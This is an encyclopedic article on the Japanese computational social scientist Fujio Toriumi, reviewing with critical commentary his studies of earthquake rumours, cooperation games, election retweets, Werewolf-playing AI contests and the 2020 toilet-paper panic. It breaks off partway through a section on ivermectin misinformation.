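# Fujio Toriumi: career, research and public role of a Japanese computational social scientist

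## Doctorate, Nagoya University and the first studies of online rumours (to 2012)

Fujio Toriumi (鳥海不二夫) is a Japanese computational social scientist and a professor in the Department of Systems Innovation at the University of Tokyo. Computational social science uses large digital data sets, network analysis and computer simulation to study society. The University of Tokyo's *TORIUMI Fujio* page lists Toriumi's subjects, including social media, complex networks, data mining, artificial intelligence and agent-based simulation, which Toriumi used in much of the early work.

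An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simple decision-makers follow rules and interact, so that researchers can observe their collective behaviour. Suppose a programmer creates a thousand simulated people, gives each a handful of friends and has each person repeat a piece of news once two friends have repeated it. Under this rule, the news may die out or reach everyone, depending on who is friends with whom. The programmer can see how the friendships affect the result by changing some of them and running the model again.

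### Simulated firms and markets at Nagoya

Toriumi received a doctorate from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2004, according to a short biography from Open Access Government, which does not include a department, thesis or supervisor. The National Institute of Informatics' *TORIUMI Fujio* entry in KAKEN, Japan's public database of government research grants, lists Toriumi as an assistant professor in Nagoya University's Graduate School of Information Science from 2007 to 2011. Neither record covers the years from 2004 to 2007. KAKEN takes its job history from grants, so the Nagoya post may have begun before the first grant. In May 2007, about six weeks into the Japanese fiscal year, Toriumi presented a paper on the grant's subject with two co-authors, which suggests that the work began before the funding.

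Japanese universities have three main academic ranks: assistant professor (助教), associate professor (准教授) and full professor (教授). Toriumi was an assistant professor until 2012, when he moved to Tokyo as an associate professor.

The first grant, for 2007–2008, was for modelling knowledge management in organisations, or how firms get one employee's knowledge to the others who need it. Toriumi's regular collaborator was Kenichiro Ishii of the same graduate school. The two worked with Yukihisa Fujita to simulate knowledge sharing in firms that employ non-regular staff, the reassignment of staff taking personal relationships into account, and the role of innovators in product development. KAKEN also lists papers on social networking sites under this grant: a model of how such a site grows, a study of regional networks over time, and an analysis of what users do. Toriumi was therefore studying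 online networks at least three years before the earthquake made the subject urgent.

Toriumi's other line of work at Nagoya was on artificial markets, agent-based simulations of traders that researchers use to study how prices behave. A real exchange reveals prices and orders but not the reasoning behind them. In an artificial market, the researcher decides how many traders follow trends, for example, and how many estimate what a share is worth, and can then look for the mixture whose prices most resemble the real ones. Toriumi worked on this kind of inference with Kiyoshi Izumi and Hiroki Matsui in a 2010 paper on estimating who takes part in a market. He and Ishii also simulated prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price serves as a forecast, to learn how that forecast comes about. A grant for 2010–2013 under Masayuki Susai of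 Nagasaki University supported this work, along with studies of why large price swings tend to follow one another.

### After the earthquake

The earthquake struck off the coast of north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Telephones failed, and people turned to Twitter. Hayashi (2012) reports in *東日本大震災でわかった緊急時コミュニケーションの難しさ*, an account of emergency communication, that tweets from Japan rose to five times the usual number and that traffic passed 5,000 tweets a second on five occasions. People spread false stories as well as useful messages. The term for these stories in the Japanese papers is *dema*, which strictly implies a deliberate lie. Most of the people who passed them on seem to have believed them, so "misinformation" is the better English term, because it covers false information whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false.

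Toriumi and five colleagues published a workshop paper the same year on how the disaster changed social media. They built one network of users who wrote to one another before the earthquake and another of users who did so after it, then compared the two. Several later studies reused their collection of tweets.

One of these, *震災による情報伝播ネットワークの変化* by Usui, Toriumi and colleagues including Ishii (2012), is a good example of how the group worked. They collected Japanese tweets addressed to a named user from two four-day periods, 7–10 March and 12–15 March, and linked any two users who had communicated. They then simulated a network for each period with the properties of the real one, but gave both the same size of 10,000 users and 40,000 links. This meant that any difference between the simulated networks came from the pattern of links and not from people tweeting more after the disaster.

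Each simulated user had a probability of passing a message on, a probability of being believed, and a delay of 1 to 30 steps of ten minutes each. The simulation gave a message to one random user, who had one chance to send it to everyone they were linked to. Those who accepted it got the same chance in turn. After 200 steps, the message had reached an average, over 200 runs, of 1.67 per cent of users in the network from before the earthquake and 2.89 per cent in the one from after it. The percentages mean little, since the researchers lacked better information and spread credibility evenly across users. The comparison between the networks is more reliable, because both ran under the same assumptions.

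The authors next turned the message into a false rumour and designated 10 per cent of users as experts who could tell it was false. Once the rumour reached an expert, a denial also began to spread.

| Share of users who believed the rumour after 200 steps | Network before the earthquake | Network after the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| No denial | 1.67% | 2.89% |
| With a denial | 0.59% | 0.80% |

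Denials cut belief in the rumour by roughly two thirds or more, mostly by reaching people before the rumour did. Of the users who received the denial, only 14.4 per cent in the earlier network and 13.0 per cent in the later one had already seen the rumour.

As a real case, Usui and colleagues studied the most notorious rumour of those days. After a fire at Cosmo Oil's refinery in Chiba, tweets warned that harmful substances would stick to the clouds and fall with the rain. In hourly counts, the rumour faded as denials spread. Usui and colleagues took this as evidence that the denials had suppressed it, although a rumour two days old might have faded anyway.

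They also write that only 14.7 per cent of the users who denied the rumour had earlier tweeted it, but this looks wrong. Shirai, Sakaki and colleagues, including Toriumi, report the same percentage in a companion paper, *Twitterにおけるデマツイートの拡散モデルの構築とデマ拡散防止モデルの推定* (2012), but as the share of users who spread the rumour and also posted a correction (1,364 of 9,275 spreaders). They found 25,883 correcting tweets. If most of those came from different people, the share of deniers who had first spread the rumour was nearer 5 per cent, which would fit the vaccine argument better.

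In *「デマの壁」仮説の検証*, Shinoda and Toriumi (2013) examined the same oddity, which they had noticed themselves. They had seen denials of rumours, but the rumours had almost never appeared in their timelines. They hypothesised that social media contain "walls" that block or correct some information as it spreads, but acknowledged that chance differences in the route and timing of information might explain the oddity just as well.

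The journal version, *After the 2011 off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (Usui, Toriumi and colleagues, 2013), has the same main result, that the network carried information, including misinformation, more easily just after the disaster. It adds that a few users believed misinformation "without being corrected". In the English translation, *Why Did False Rumors Diffuse after the 2011 Earthquake* (Mase, Toriumi and colleagues, 2015), the phrase became "despite being corrected", which instead implies that these users resisted correction. The 2012 simulation supports the original wording. In that model, believers stop believing once they take in a denial, so those who still believe at the end never took one in.

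### A rumour as an epidemic

Shirai and colleagues approached the problem through epidemiology. *SIR-Extended Information Diffusion Model of False Rumor and its Prevention Strategy* (Okada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2014) grew out of their work and presents the best-known form of the model. KAKEN lists Satoshi Kurihara as the paper's first author, but the journal lists Yoshiyuki Okada first and Kurihara last. The conference papers of 2012 and 2013 explain how the model works.

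The starting point is the SIR model of Kermack and McKendrick, from 1927. It sorts a population into S (susceptible, not yet ill), I (infected) and R (recovered and immune). Okada, Sakaki and colleagues (2013), in *拡張SIRモデルによるTwitterでのデマ拡散過程の解析*, write it as follows, with ρ for the rate of each change:

    dS/dt = −ρ(S→I)·I·S
    dI/dt =  ρ(S→I)·I·S − ρ(I→R)·I
    dR/dt =  ρ(I→R)·I

The first line means that people fall ill at a rate proportional to the number of meetings between the sick and the healthy. The last line means that a fixed share of the sick recovers in each unit of time, whatever anyone else does.

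Rumours break that last assumption. Nobody recovers from a false belief just by waiting, the authors reasoned; a correction has to arrive. The correction spreads from person to person too, so the model needs two contagions, and someone who sees the correction first can go straight from S to R without ever catching the rumour. Many people also read a tweet and do nothing, so the authors added two silent states. In the new model S has seen neither message, I_get has seen the rumour, I has posted it, R_get has seen the correction and R has posted it. And since a tweet reaches mainly the author's followers, the authors scaled every meeting by F/N, the average number of followers divided by the number of users. With k for F/N, the equations become:

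    dS/dt     = −k·I·S − k·R·S
    dI_get/dt = (1 − ρ(S→I))·k·I·S − ρ(I_get→I)·k·I_get·I − k·I_get·R
    dI/dt     = ρ(S→I)·k·I·S + ρ(I_get→I)·k·I_get·I − k·I·R
    dR_get/dt = k·R·[(1 − ρ(S→R))·S + (1 − ρ(I_get→R))·I_get
                + (1 − ρ(I→R))·I − ρ(R_get→R)·R_get]
    dR/dt     = k·R·[ρ(S→R)·S + ρ(I_get→R)·I_get
                + ρ(I→R)·I + ρ(R_get→R)·R_get]

In the third line, newcomers who see the rumour become spreaders with probability ρ(S→I), and some silent readers become spreaders later. The final term, −k·I·R, removes every spreader whom a correction reaches. Some of them post the correction and the rest only read it, but all of them stop spreading the rumour. Corrections therefore always work in the model, so it cannot be used to test whether they do.

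To set the rates, Shirai and colleagues searched the tweets of 11–24 March for the Cosmo Oil story. They counted a tweet as the rumour if it mentioned umbrellas or raincoats, and as a correction if it used words such as "lie" or "chain mail". They found 9,652 rumour tweets and 25,883 corrections. Followers were 2.04 times as likely to pass on a correction as the rumour. They set ρ(S→I) at 0.05, ρ(S→R) at 2.04 times that, and ρ(I→R) at the observed 0.147. They left the two silent states out of the simulation because nobody can count the people who only read a tweet. Over 100 runs on a network of 50,000 nodes, the simulated curves broadly followed the real ones. This was a modest success, since the rates came from the same rumour that the model reproduced.

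Keyword sorting is also crude, and Toriumi worked on better methods with other collaborators. In *東日本大震災時のTwitter上のデマの収集と分析* (2013), Ishizu, Akiyama and Toriumi had people judge whether tweets contained false rumours and built a database from the answers. In *東日本大震災時のツイート分析によるデマ判別に有用な特徴抽出*, Enomoto, Uchida and Toriumi looked for features of a tweet that could help expose a rumour quickly.

### Who should post the correction?

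The prevention strategy starts from a practical question. Suppose someone can ask one Twitter user to post the first correction: who should it be? Shirai and colleagues compared four choices, with 100 runs for each:

- a random user;
- the user who started the rumour;
- a hub, meaning one of the 524 nodes in 50,000 with at least 2,000 incoming links;
- the user with the most followers among those who had posted the rumour.

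The correction spread no faster from the rumour's originator than from a random user. It spread faster from well-connected users, and slightly, though not clearly, faster still if they already knew about the rumour. The paper suggests another advantage of choosing such users, which is that they may be easier to persuade. It measured how many users had posted the correction but did not report how many fewer people the rumour fooled.

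Evidence from outside the simulation suggests that hubs can spread both rumours and corrections. Yuki Yasuda of Kansai University, who led a grant project on social media and public opinion in which Toriumi took part, examined 40,711 rumour-related tweets posted after the earthquake. Yasuda (2013), in *ソーシャルメディア上の情報拡散の特性*, confirmed that hubs speed up the spread of information, and blamed much of the damage on "ignorant influencers" with many followers and little knowledge. *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* traces how a single correction from a city hall's account spread very widely.

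A harder problem for the strategy lies in the group's own later figures. Okada and colleagues extended the analysis in 2013 to seven rumours and sorted them by whether they came in one burst or several, and by whether rumour and correction spread at the same time. The single-burst stories were about events: an explosion, a donation, a death. The two that kept coming back were that iodine in gargling medicine or kelp protects against radiation, and that people in other regions should save electricity to help the Tokyo area. A reader needs some expertise to see through either. The authors simulated only the five single-burst rumours, with these rates:

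| Rumour | Newcomer passes on the rumour | Newcomer passes on the correction | Spreader posts the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic rain from Cosmo Oil | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.147 |
| Turkey donates 10 billion yen | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.016 |
| Japan refused Taiwan's donations | 0.06 | 0.0072 | 0.026 |
| The creator of Pokémon died in the tsunami | 0.21 | 0.357 | 0.088 |
| Donations to Fuji TV go to the Japan Committee for UNICEF | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

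In three of the five cases, people were less willing to pass on the correction than the rumour, and in the Taiwanese case they were only about one-eighth as willing. The 2012 paper tested its hubs only on the Cosmo Oil rumour, where the correction was more contagious than the rumour. A hub can give a correction a large first audience, but if hardly anyone in that audience repeats it, the advantage may not last long. The 2012 and 2013 papers did not test that case.

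The equations also treat all users alike. The group's next model, which Kurihara outlined in a 2014 talk, *The Multi agent based Information Diffusion Model for False Rumor Diffusion Analysis*, dropped this simplification. Each user has a degree of influence, calculated with PageRank, an algorithm that rates a node by the standing of the nodes that link to it. Users also differ in their interest in the topic and in how readily they believe what they read. Kurihara's example was the iodine rumour, a recurring rumour of the kind the 2013 simulations had left out.

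## Associate professor in Tokyo: cooperation, elections, werewolf AI and the JSAI

The National Institute of Informatics first records Toriumi at the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering in fiscal 2012, which began that April. Toriumi remained an associate professor there until becoming a professor in 2020. Toriumi belongs to the socioeconomic side of the Department of Systems Innovation (システム創成学専攻), which studies and designs large systems in which technology, people and institutions depend on one another. The university's faculty page lists Toriumi's research under social data analysis, social simulation and AI in society.

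Other researchers brought Toriumi into projects far from social media. The grants in KAKEN include ones on the tacit knowledge of experts, the historical and territorial disputes between Japan and South Korea, and imaging for heart failure. In 2018 Toriumi and a group of medical researchers published a paper on making artificial brain scans with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. But the two grants Toriumi led after the move were both about cooperation.

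### Why anyone contributes

Researchers often study cooperation with a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains more by contributing nothing. In a simple version, four players have 100 yen each, and whatever they put into a common pot is doubled and split equally among them. If all four put in everything, each ends with 200 yen. If one player keeps the 100 yen, the pot holds 300, doubles to 600 and pays 150 to each, so the free rider ends with 250 and the others with 150. A player gets back only half a yen for every yen contributed, whatever the others do. If all four therefore contribute nothing, each ends with 100 yen instead of the 200 they would have had by all contributing everything.

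Punishment can make free riding unprofitable. Suppose each of the three contributors pays 10 yen to take 30 yen from the free rider, who then ends with 160 yen, less than the 200 that contributing would have brought. But because punishing costs money, each contributor has a reason to leave it to the others. If one does so, the free rider ends with 190 yen, still less than 200. If two do so, the free rider ends with 220 yen and is better off than if they had contributed.

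A second-order sanction rewards or punishes people for how they reward or punish others. In the example, a fine of 20 yen for failing to punish would make punishing the cheaper choice. Somebody still has to impose that fine, so part of the problem remains, one level up. Rewards can form a similar chain. On a website whose users write the content, a post is a contribution, a comment rewards the post, and a reply to the comment rewards the commenter.

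Toriumi's grant for 2016–2018 was called "High-order reward punishment systems solves social dilemmas". Much of the work under it applied the theory to online services. Toriumi, Yuki Hirahara and Toshiharu Sugawara looked for the conditions under which cooperation prevails on networks that include real Facebook data. Toriumi also worked with Hitoshi Yamamoto and Isamu Okada, the most regular partners in this research, looking for an effective incentive system for groupware, the software colleagues use to share information. This was close to the subject of the first Nagoya grant.

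The same three published "A belief in rewards accelerates cooperation on consumer-generated media" in the *Journal of Computational Social Science* in 2019. Consumer-generated media are sites that depend on their users' posts and reviews. An example shows why belief could matter separately from the rewards themselves. Suppose that writing a review takes effort worth 10 yen and that a grateful reply is worth 25 yen to the writer. Writing is worthwhile if the chance of a reply is above 40 per cent, but the writer has to decide before any reply arrives. Someone who expects replies half the time will write, while someone who expects them a fifth of the time will not, even if both would get the same number. A site could therefore gain contributions by making existing rewards easier to see. Toriumi, Yamamoto and Okada pursued this idea in a 2020 paper, "Rewards Visualization System Promotes Information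 Provision". The two titles give the direction of the effects but not their size.

### When punishment costs nothing

The second grant, "Social design for excess punishment and risk reduction under the zero information cost society" (2019–2022), dealt with excessive rather than insufficient punishment. In the four-player game, too few people punish because punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff. Online, condemning a stranger takes seconds. A fine of just over 50 yen would be enough to deter the free rider. But if a thousand onlookers can each take one yen without losing anything themselves, the free rider loses 1,000 yen, even if no onlooker wanted so harsh a penalty.

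The keywords for grants Toriumi has led include online flaming (炎上), in which a crowd turns on a person or organisation, and slacktivism, or support for a cause through gestures that take almost no effort. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view but keep quiet because they wrongly think that most others hold it. Toriumi's laboratory brochure describes a simulation of pluralistic ignorance in which each simulated person estimates what others think and avoids voicing an opinion that would cause conflict. The model reproduces how pluralistic ignorance arises, persists and breaks down. It also produces a spiral of silence, in which some people's silence pushes the opinions that others voice towards an extreme. Because the researchers built conflict avoidance into the model, the results show that it could be enough to cause these effects, but not how often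 it does.

One of the flaming cases that Toriumi studied involved the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's main learned society for AI. In January 2014 the society renamed its journal *Artificial Intelligence* and gave it a new cover, which showed a young woman holding a broom, with a cable plugged into her back. In the preface, *Announcement on name change and new cover design*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) acknowledged that the design might surprise readers. Critics called it sexist, and the society had apologised by 10 January, according to the news report *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014).

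The society then made the dispute a subject of research. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 2 (March. 2014)* includes a special issue on the flaming, which Kurihara and Matsuo themselves edited. For it, Toriumi, Takeshi Sakaki and Naoki Okazaki analysed tweets to find out what people thought of the redesign. Sakaki and Kurihara had both worked with Toriumi on the earthquake rumours. Other articles examined the cover as visual representation and discussed how people should give AI human form. Hirotaka Osawa, who wrote the article on human form, returned to the debate in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015).

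Toriumi is a member of the JSAI, according to a biography in Open Access Government, and has often published with the society. Its *Transactions* carried a paper by Shohei Usui and Toriumi in 2015 on the network features that affect how information spreads, and two papers on Werewolf in 2021. The only office the biography lists is a seat on the board of the Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems. Neither the biography nor the university's faculty page mentions a JSAI office, committee post or award.

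### Who retweeted the parties in 2017

The earthquake studies examined how messages spread. By Japan's general election of October 2017, Twitter had become a normal part of campaigning, and the parties had an interest in knowing whom their messages reached. In *Analysis of Political Party Twitter Accounts' Retweeters During Japan's 2017 Election*, Yoshida and Toriumi (2018) reasoned that a retweet by someone who constantly tweets about politics probably reaches people who already support the party, while a retweet by someone who rarely mentions politics may reach people who would not otherwise have seen the message.

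They started with 42.7 million Japanese retweets, collected between 28 September, when the lower house was dissolved, and 23 October, the day after the vote. Of these, 732,861 were retweets of six parties' official accounts, by 84,043 users. Tweets from the Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), the largest opposition party, accounted for more than two-thirds of these party retweets. The CDP had the most followers and had posted 904 tweets, against 280 from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP).

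The table gives the share of each party's retweeters who also retweeted one of the two largest parties.

| Retweeters of | Also retweeted the LDP | Also retweeted the CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party | – | 10.1% |
| Constitutional Democratic Party | 4.3% | – |
| Party of Hope | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| Komeito | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| Japanese Communist Party | 7.0% | 70.8% |
| Japan Innovation Party | 38.0% | 13.1% |

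The LDP and the CDP thus had largely separate audiences. Of the people who retweeted the Communist Party, 70.8 per cent also retweeted the CDP, while only 14.8 per cent of CDP retweeters also retweeted the Communist Party. Yoshida and Toriumi took this as a sign that sympathy between the parties ran mainly one way, but the percentages do not support that reading. Both are calculated from the same group, the people who retweeted both parties, and they differ only because the CDP had nearly five times as many retweeters.

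To find out what kind of people the retweeters were, the authors gathered 197 million of their tweets, going back to 2007. They sorted 9,500 tweets by hand into political and general, and trained three programs on 70 per cent of them. The best, a convolutional neural network, classified 83.9 per cent of the other 30 per cent correctly. It classified 5.9 per cent of all 197 million tweets as political. An error rate of 16 per cent is large compared with that share, so the results for individual users must be rough.

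Yoshida and Toriumi then described each user by three ratios: the share of tweets that were retweets, the share of the user's own tweets that were political, and the share of retweets that were political. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort users with similar ratios into seven groups. In one group, most tweets were retweets and about 81 per cent of the users' own tweets were political. In another, users also retweeted often but seldom touched on politics. For each party, they calculated the share of its retweeters in each group, then correlated these profiles between parties. A correlation of 1 would mean that two parties' profiles rose and fell together perfectly.

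The LDP and the CDP had a correlation of 0.82. Their retweeters were different people who behaved in much the same way, and neither party seems to have been better than the other at reaching people outside politics. The paper describes the Communists as unlike the rest because they correlated highly only with the Japan Innovation Party. But Komeito was almost as distinct, with an average correlation of 0.38 with the other five parties, compared with 0.36 for the Communists.

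Each correlation also rests on just seven pairs of numbers. The seven groups contain 45,017 users, just over half of the 84,043. The paper does not explain the gap, but the second ratio cannot be calculated for users who only retweet, because they have no tweets of their own. If the analysis left such users out, it excluded many of the people who mainly passed on messages.

### Teaching programs to play Werewolf

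Toriumi's faculty page lists social media, online markets and communication games as sources of social data. The game in question is Werewolf, also known as Mafia, in which players talk, lie and vote. Werewolf AI, or AIWolf, is a research project and contest for programs that play it.

The contest's five-player version has one werewolf, one seer, one "possessed" player and two ordinary villagers. Nobody knows the others' roles. Each day the players talk and then vote to execute one player. Each night the werewolf kills someone, and the seer learns whether one chosen player is a werewolf. The villagers win by executing the werewolf. The possessed player is human but wins if the werewolf does, and so has reason to mislead the villagers. Two players die each day, one by vote and one by attack, so the villagers usually have two votes to find the werewolf.

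If two players both claim to be the seer, at least one is lying, but the liar may be the werewolf, whom the village has to execute, or the possessed player, whose execution would waste a vote. Unlike a chess or Go program, which can see the whole board, a werewolf program has to work out what others are hiding from what they say, while giving them reasons to believe its own story. To lie well, it must keep track of the true situation, the false one it has described, and how each looks to the other players.

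An early paper by Kengo Kajiwara, Toriumi and six colleagues, *強化学習を用いた人狼における最適戦略の抽出* (2014), made the task manageable by removing most of the language. They designed a protocol, a small artificial language for what people usually say in the game. The sentence "Yesterday I divined A, and A was a werewolf" becomes two statements, that the speaker divined A and that A is a werewolf, inside a "declare" command with a degree of confidence. A program could then use reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to learn what to say without understanding Japanese. In *Simulation of the Werewolf Game using Action Probability*, Hirata, Inaba and colleagues calculated from records of human games how likely a person was to take each action in a given situation, and built players that acted with the same probabilities.

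The organisers say the contest began in 2014. It has a protocol division and a natural-language division, in which programs converse in ordinary Japanese or English. Entrants connect their programs to a central server, which assigns the roles and runs the games. The organisers hoped that an open contest would improve the programs, as each year's developers learned from the previous year's. In 2016 Toriumi, Daisuke Katagami, Osawa, Michimasa Inaba, Kosuke Shinoda and Yoshinobu Kano described the project in a 168-page book, *人狼知能 だます・見破る・説得する人工知能* ("Werewolf intelligence: AI that deceives, sees through deception and persuades").

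In *Analysis of Strategic Evolution Structure of 5-player Werewolf Based on Simulation*, Takeda and Toriumi (2021) used records of past contests to show that later programs were stronger than earlier ones. They also simulated how strategies evolve, repeatedly searching for one that did better than those in use at the time, to see whether play would settle on a strategy that always won. It never settled, and the strategies kept changing in cycles.

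Such a cycle might begin with villagers believing anyone who claims to be the seer, so false claims work. As false claims become common, villagers stop believing them and players gain less by making them, until trust becomes reasonable again. Osawa and two colleagues (2017), in *進化シミュレーションを用いた３人人狼の分析*, had found something similar in a three-player game, where lying took over for a time but no stable solution emerged. The laboratory brochure describes the five-player result as proof that strategies do not converge, which is too strong for a simulation, but the agreement between the two studies makes the result more credible. Atsushi Takeda presented an earlier version, *Simulation of Strategic Evolution in 5-player Werewolf* (2019), at the JSAI's annual conference while a master's student in Toriumi's laboratory. Takeda won one of the conference's awards for oral presentations, as the University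 of Tokyo announced in November 2019.

The contest's scoring also had a weakness. Takashi Otsuki of Yamagata University, one of Toriumi's fellow organisers, studied the records of the third international contest and reported in KAKEN that the programs with the highest win rates spoke less than the others, while those that produced complex sentences won less often. Programs that say little avoid mistakes, but rewarding them for it will not produce programs that persuade. Otsuki proposed that each program should also report its guesses about the other players' roles, so that judges could score the accuracy of those guesses as well as wins.

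### Language models enter the contest

Large language models made the natural-language division far more practical. In 2024 the organisers raised the response limit from five seconds to one minute because they expected many entrants to use outside services such as ChatGPT. They had set the shorter limit because they hoped eventually to have physical characters play in real time. Eight teams entered programs that spoke Japanese, and five of them also entered English versions. *AIWolfDial 2024* (Kano, Sahashi and colleagues, 2024), a report that Toriumi co-wrote, found a large improvement over the previous year and credited it to language models. Some programs still acted in ways that contradicted what they said.

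The entrants' descriptions show that using the models still took a lot of work. A team from Honda found that when five copies of its program played together, they all tended to begin with phrases like "Everyone, listen", so it told the model not to use the word "everyone". When the program played the seer and found a werewolf, it pressed the werewolf to confess. No werewolf did, and the other players became more likely to suspect the seer.

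In the 2024 contest, GPTaku, by Takuma Okada and Takeshi Ito of the University of Electro-Communications, had ChatGPT write a statement, true or false, for every available strategy and then choose the best. By the 2025 contest, Okada and Ito had written the strategies as fixed rules, based on those of expert human players, and used ChatGPT only to word the statements. In games against itself, the new version successfully used a bluff in which an ordinary villager claims to be the seer.

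The 2025 contest added a game for 13 players, with three werewolves who can confer secretly at night. Six teams entered it. Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), again including Toriumi, found in *AIWolfDial 2025* that the conversation was less fluent and less sensitive to context than they had expected from recent models. They attributed this to the complicated relationships among so many players. The rules may have contributed, since each program could speak only four times a day, in messages of at most 125 characters, or 250 if it addressed another player by name. Newer models have since overtaken those the entrants used, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, so the result is a poor guide to what programs could do in the same game now.

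Otsuki has meanwhile returned to the game records with language-model methods. In *Vote Prediction of AI Werewolf Using a Transformer*, presented at the JSAI's 2026 conference, Takahashi and Otsuki treated the records as an artificial language and trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict how players would vote. They first removed everything that a single player could not have known, so the network's predictions used only information available to someone in the game.

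## Professor and head of a research group: measuring misinformation

The National Institute of Informatics lists Toriumi as both associate professor and professor for fiscal 2020, the year he was promoted, and as professor from then through its latest entry, for 2025.

The group analyses and simulates society, and also works with specialists in fields such as medicine and agriculture to apply AI, according to the University of Tokyo's faculty page. One project in the laboratory's brochure tries to predict which lapsed users of an online marketplace, where individuals sell to one another, will return. The predictions were accurate for buyers but less so for sellers, and when a seller returned, the buyers who followed that seller became more likely to return. Another project simulates how travellers choose between means of transport. A third examines influencers on services such as YouTube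 and TikTok who spread disinformation, to find out how and why they started.

Toriumi worked on the misinformation studies with Ryusuke Iizuka, Mao Nishiguchi and Cameron Lai, all at the University of Tokyo. Two other regular partners had worked with him on earlier projects. Mitsuo Yoshida, now at the University of Tsukuba, co-wrote the 2017 election study. Takeshi Sakaki, who worked on the earthquake rumours, is a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's news report *The University of Tokyo performs analysis on the characteristics of Japanese anti-vaxxers* (2024). In 2020 Toriumi, Sakaki and Yoshida published an early paper on the emotions people expressed on social media as Covid-19 spread. Another partner, Masanori Takano, works at the internet company CyberAgent, which runs its own online services.

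In 2021 Maruzen published *計算社会科学入門* ("Introduction to Computational Social Science"), a 322-page textbook that KAKEN lists under Toriumi's name.

### Can a correction do harm?

The group's 2014 rumour model treated a correction as more successful the further it spread. A run on toilet paper at the start of the pandemic suggested that this assumption was not always right. In late February 2020, some Japanese Twitter users claimed that toilet paper would run short. Factories had plenty, but deliveries could not keep up with demand, and shelves emptied in many places. Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021) recount in *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied the rumour and asked people to shop calmly.

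In the journal version, *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption* (2022), Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues compare tweets with sales. They collected 4.48 million tweets about toilet paper and similar goods, posted between 21 February and 10 March. They read the 10,000 most retweeted and sorted 1,868 of them into five types, leaving out the rest, which included jokes.

| Type of tweet | Tweets | Accounts that retweeted them |
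|---|---|---|
| Correction | 949 | 356,944 |
| Correction that also reported empty shelves | 255 | 119,141 |
| Report of empty shelves | 650 | 72,597 |
| Rumour | 11 | 582 |
| Rumour that also reported empty shelves | 3 | 207 |

The rumour of a shortage had hardly spread. In a government survey cited in the paper, only 6.2 per cent of people believed it.

To estimate how many people saw each type of tweet, the researchers counted the followers of everyone who had posted or retweeted it, removed duplicates and took 24 per cent of the total, a share based on Twitter's count of daily users. They repeated this for each day and each combination of types. Over the period, people who saw only corrections accounted for 19.5 million views, those who saw both corrections and reports of empty shelves for 21.6 million, and those who saw only the rumour for about 42,000.

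The sales figures came from the tills of 1,200 supermarkets. The authors used an index that compares each day with the same weekday a year earlier:

    S = (sales on day t / sales on day t − 364) − 1

On the sales index, 0 means no change and 1 means that sales doubled. The index peaked on 28 February, the same day as views of the corrections. Because the different kinds of views tended to rise and fall together, the researchers first combined them into principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums. A regression on three of these components explained 96.3 per cent of the variation in sales. Exposure to corrections alone had the largest weight, 0.70, followed by exposure to corrections together with reports of empty shelves, at 0.50.

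The paper suggests pluralistic ignorance as the explanation. Few people believed the rumour, but anyone who read a correction learned that other people might believe it. If those people were about to clear the shelves, it made sense to buy before they did.

This is plausible, but the regression is weaker evidence than its close fit implies. It covers only 19 days. People who saw the rumour, a correction and a report of empty shelves had a weight of 0.46, nearly as high as the second-placed group's, although they accounted for only 129,000 views, so it is hard to rule out the rumour entirely as a cause. Empty shelves may also have prompted the tweets, and television may have influenced both. Iizuka and colleagues assumed that the tweets affected the buying, and they acknowledge that this still needs to be tested and that the mass media need to be taken into account.

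They then used the regression in a simulation of the real follower network, varying how readily users passed on each message. When users seldom passed on the rumour, more corrections always increased buying. When they passed it on at least 10 per cent of the time, as with a believable rumour, some correction reduced buying but too much raised it again.

Since nobody can control that amount on an open network, the paper proposed that users share a correction only if they have already seen the rumour. When the simulated users followed this rule, the index, added up over the 19 days, fell from 18.85 to 9.18, or 48.7 per cent of its real value. Sales would have fallen by less, from an actual average of about twice the previous year's level to about one and a half times that level.

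Views of corrections fell from 41.0 million to 12.8 million, while views of the rumour rose from about 60,000 to 107,000. Those totals leave out people who saw both, so part of the rise may come from people who would have seen the rumour anyway but no longer saw a correction. The fall in buying was also close to inevitable, because the model treats corrections as a cause of buying and two-thirds of them were removed.

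The rule makes most sense for panic buying, where people have a reason to act on what others might believe. It would work poorly for the earthquake rumour that iodine in gargling medicine protects against radiation, because learning that others believe this gives nobody a reason to drink it. Corrections can also work well. In *The variant of efforts avoiding strain*, Lim, Toriumi and colleagues (2023) studied how Twitter users replaced "strain", a scientifically inaccurate term for new forms of the coronavirus, with the accurate "variant". The share using "variant" was already rising at the end of December 2020.

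### The same claims in several languages

The earthquake and toilet-paper rumours were Japanese and spread on Japanese Twitter. Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida then studied claims that crossed between languages, beginning with those about ivermectin. A Japanese scientist discovered this antiparasitic drug, which became popular as a supposed Covid-19 treatment after a 2020 laboratory study found that it inhibited the virus. Large trials in patients found no benefit.

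Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023), in *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, collected retweets that mentioned the drug between February 2020 and March 2022. They found 2.09 million in English, from 698,484 users, and 3.06 million in Japanese, from 259,151 users. The Japanese-language users averaged almost 12 retweets each, compared with about three for the English-language users.

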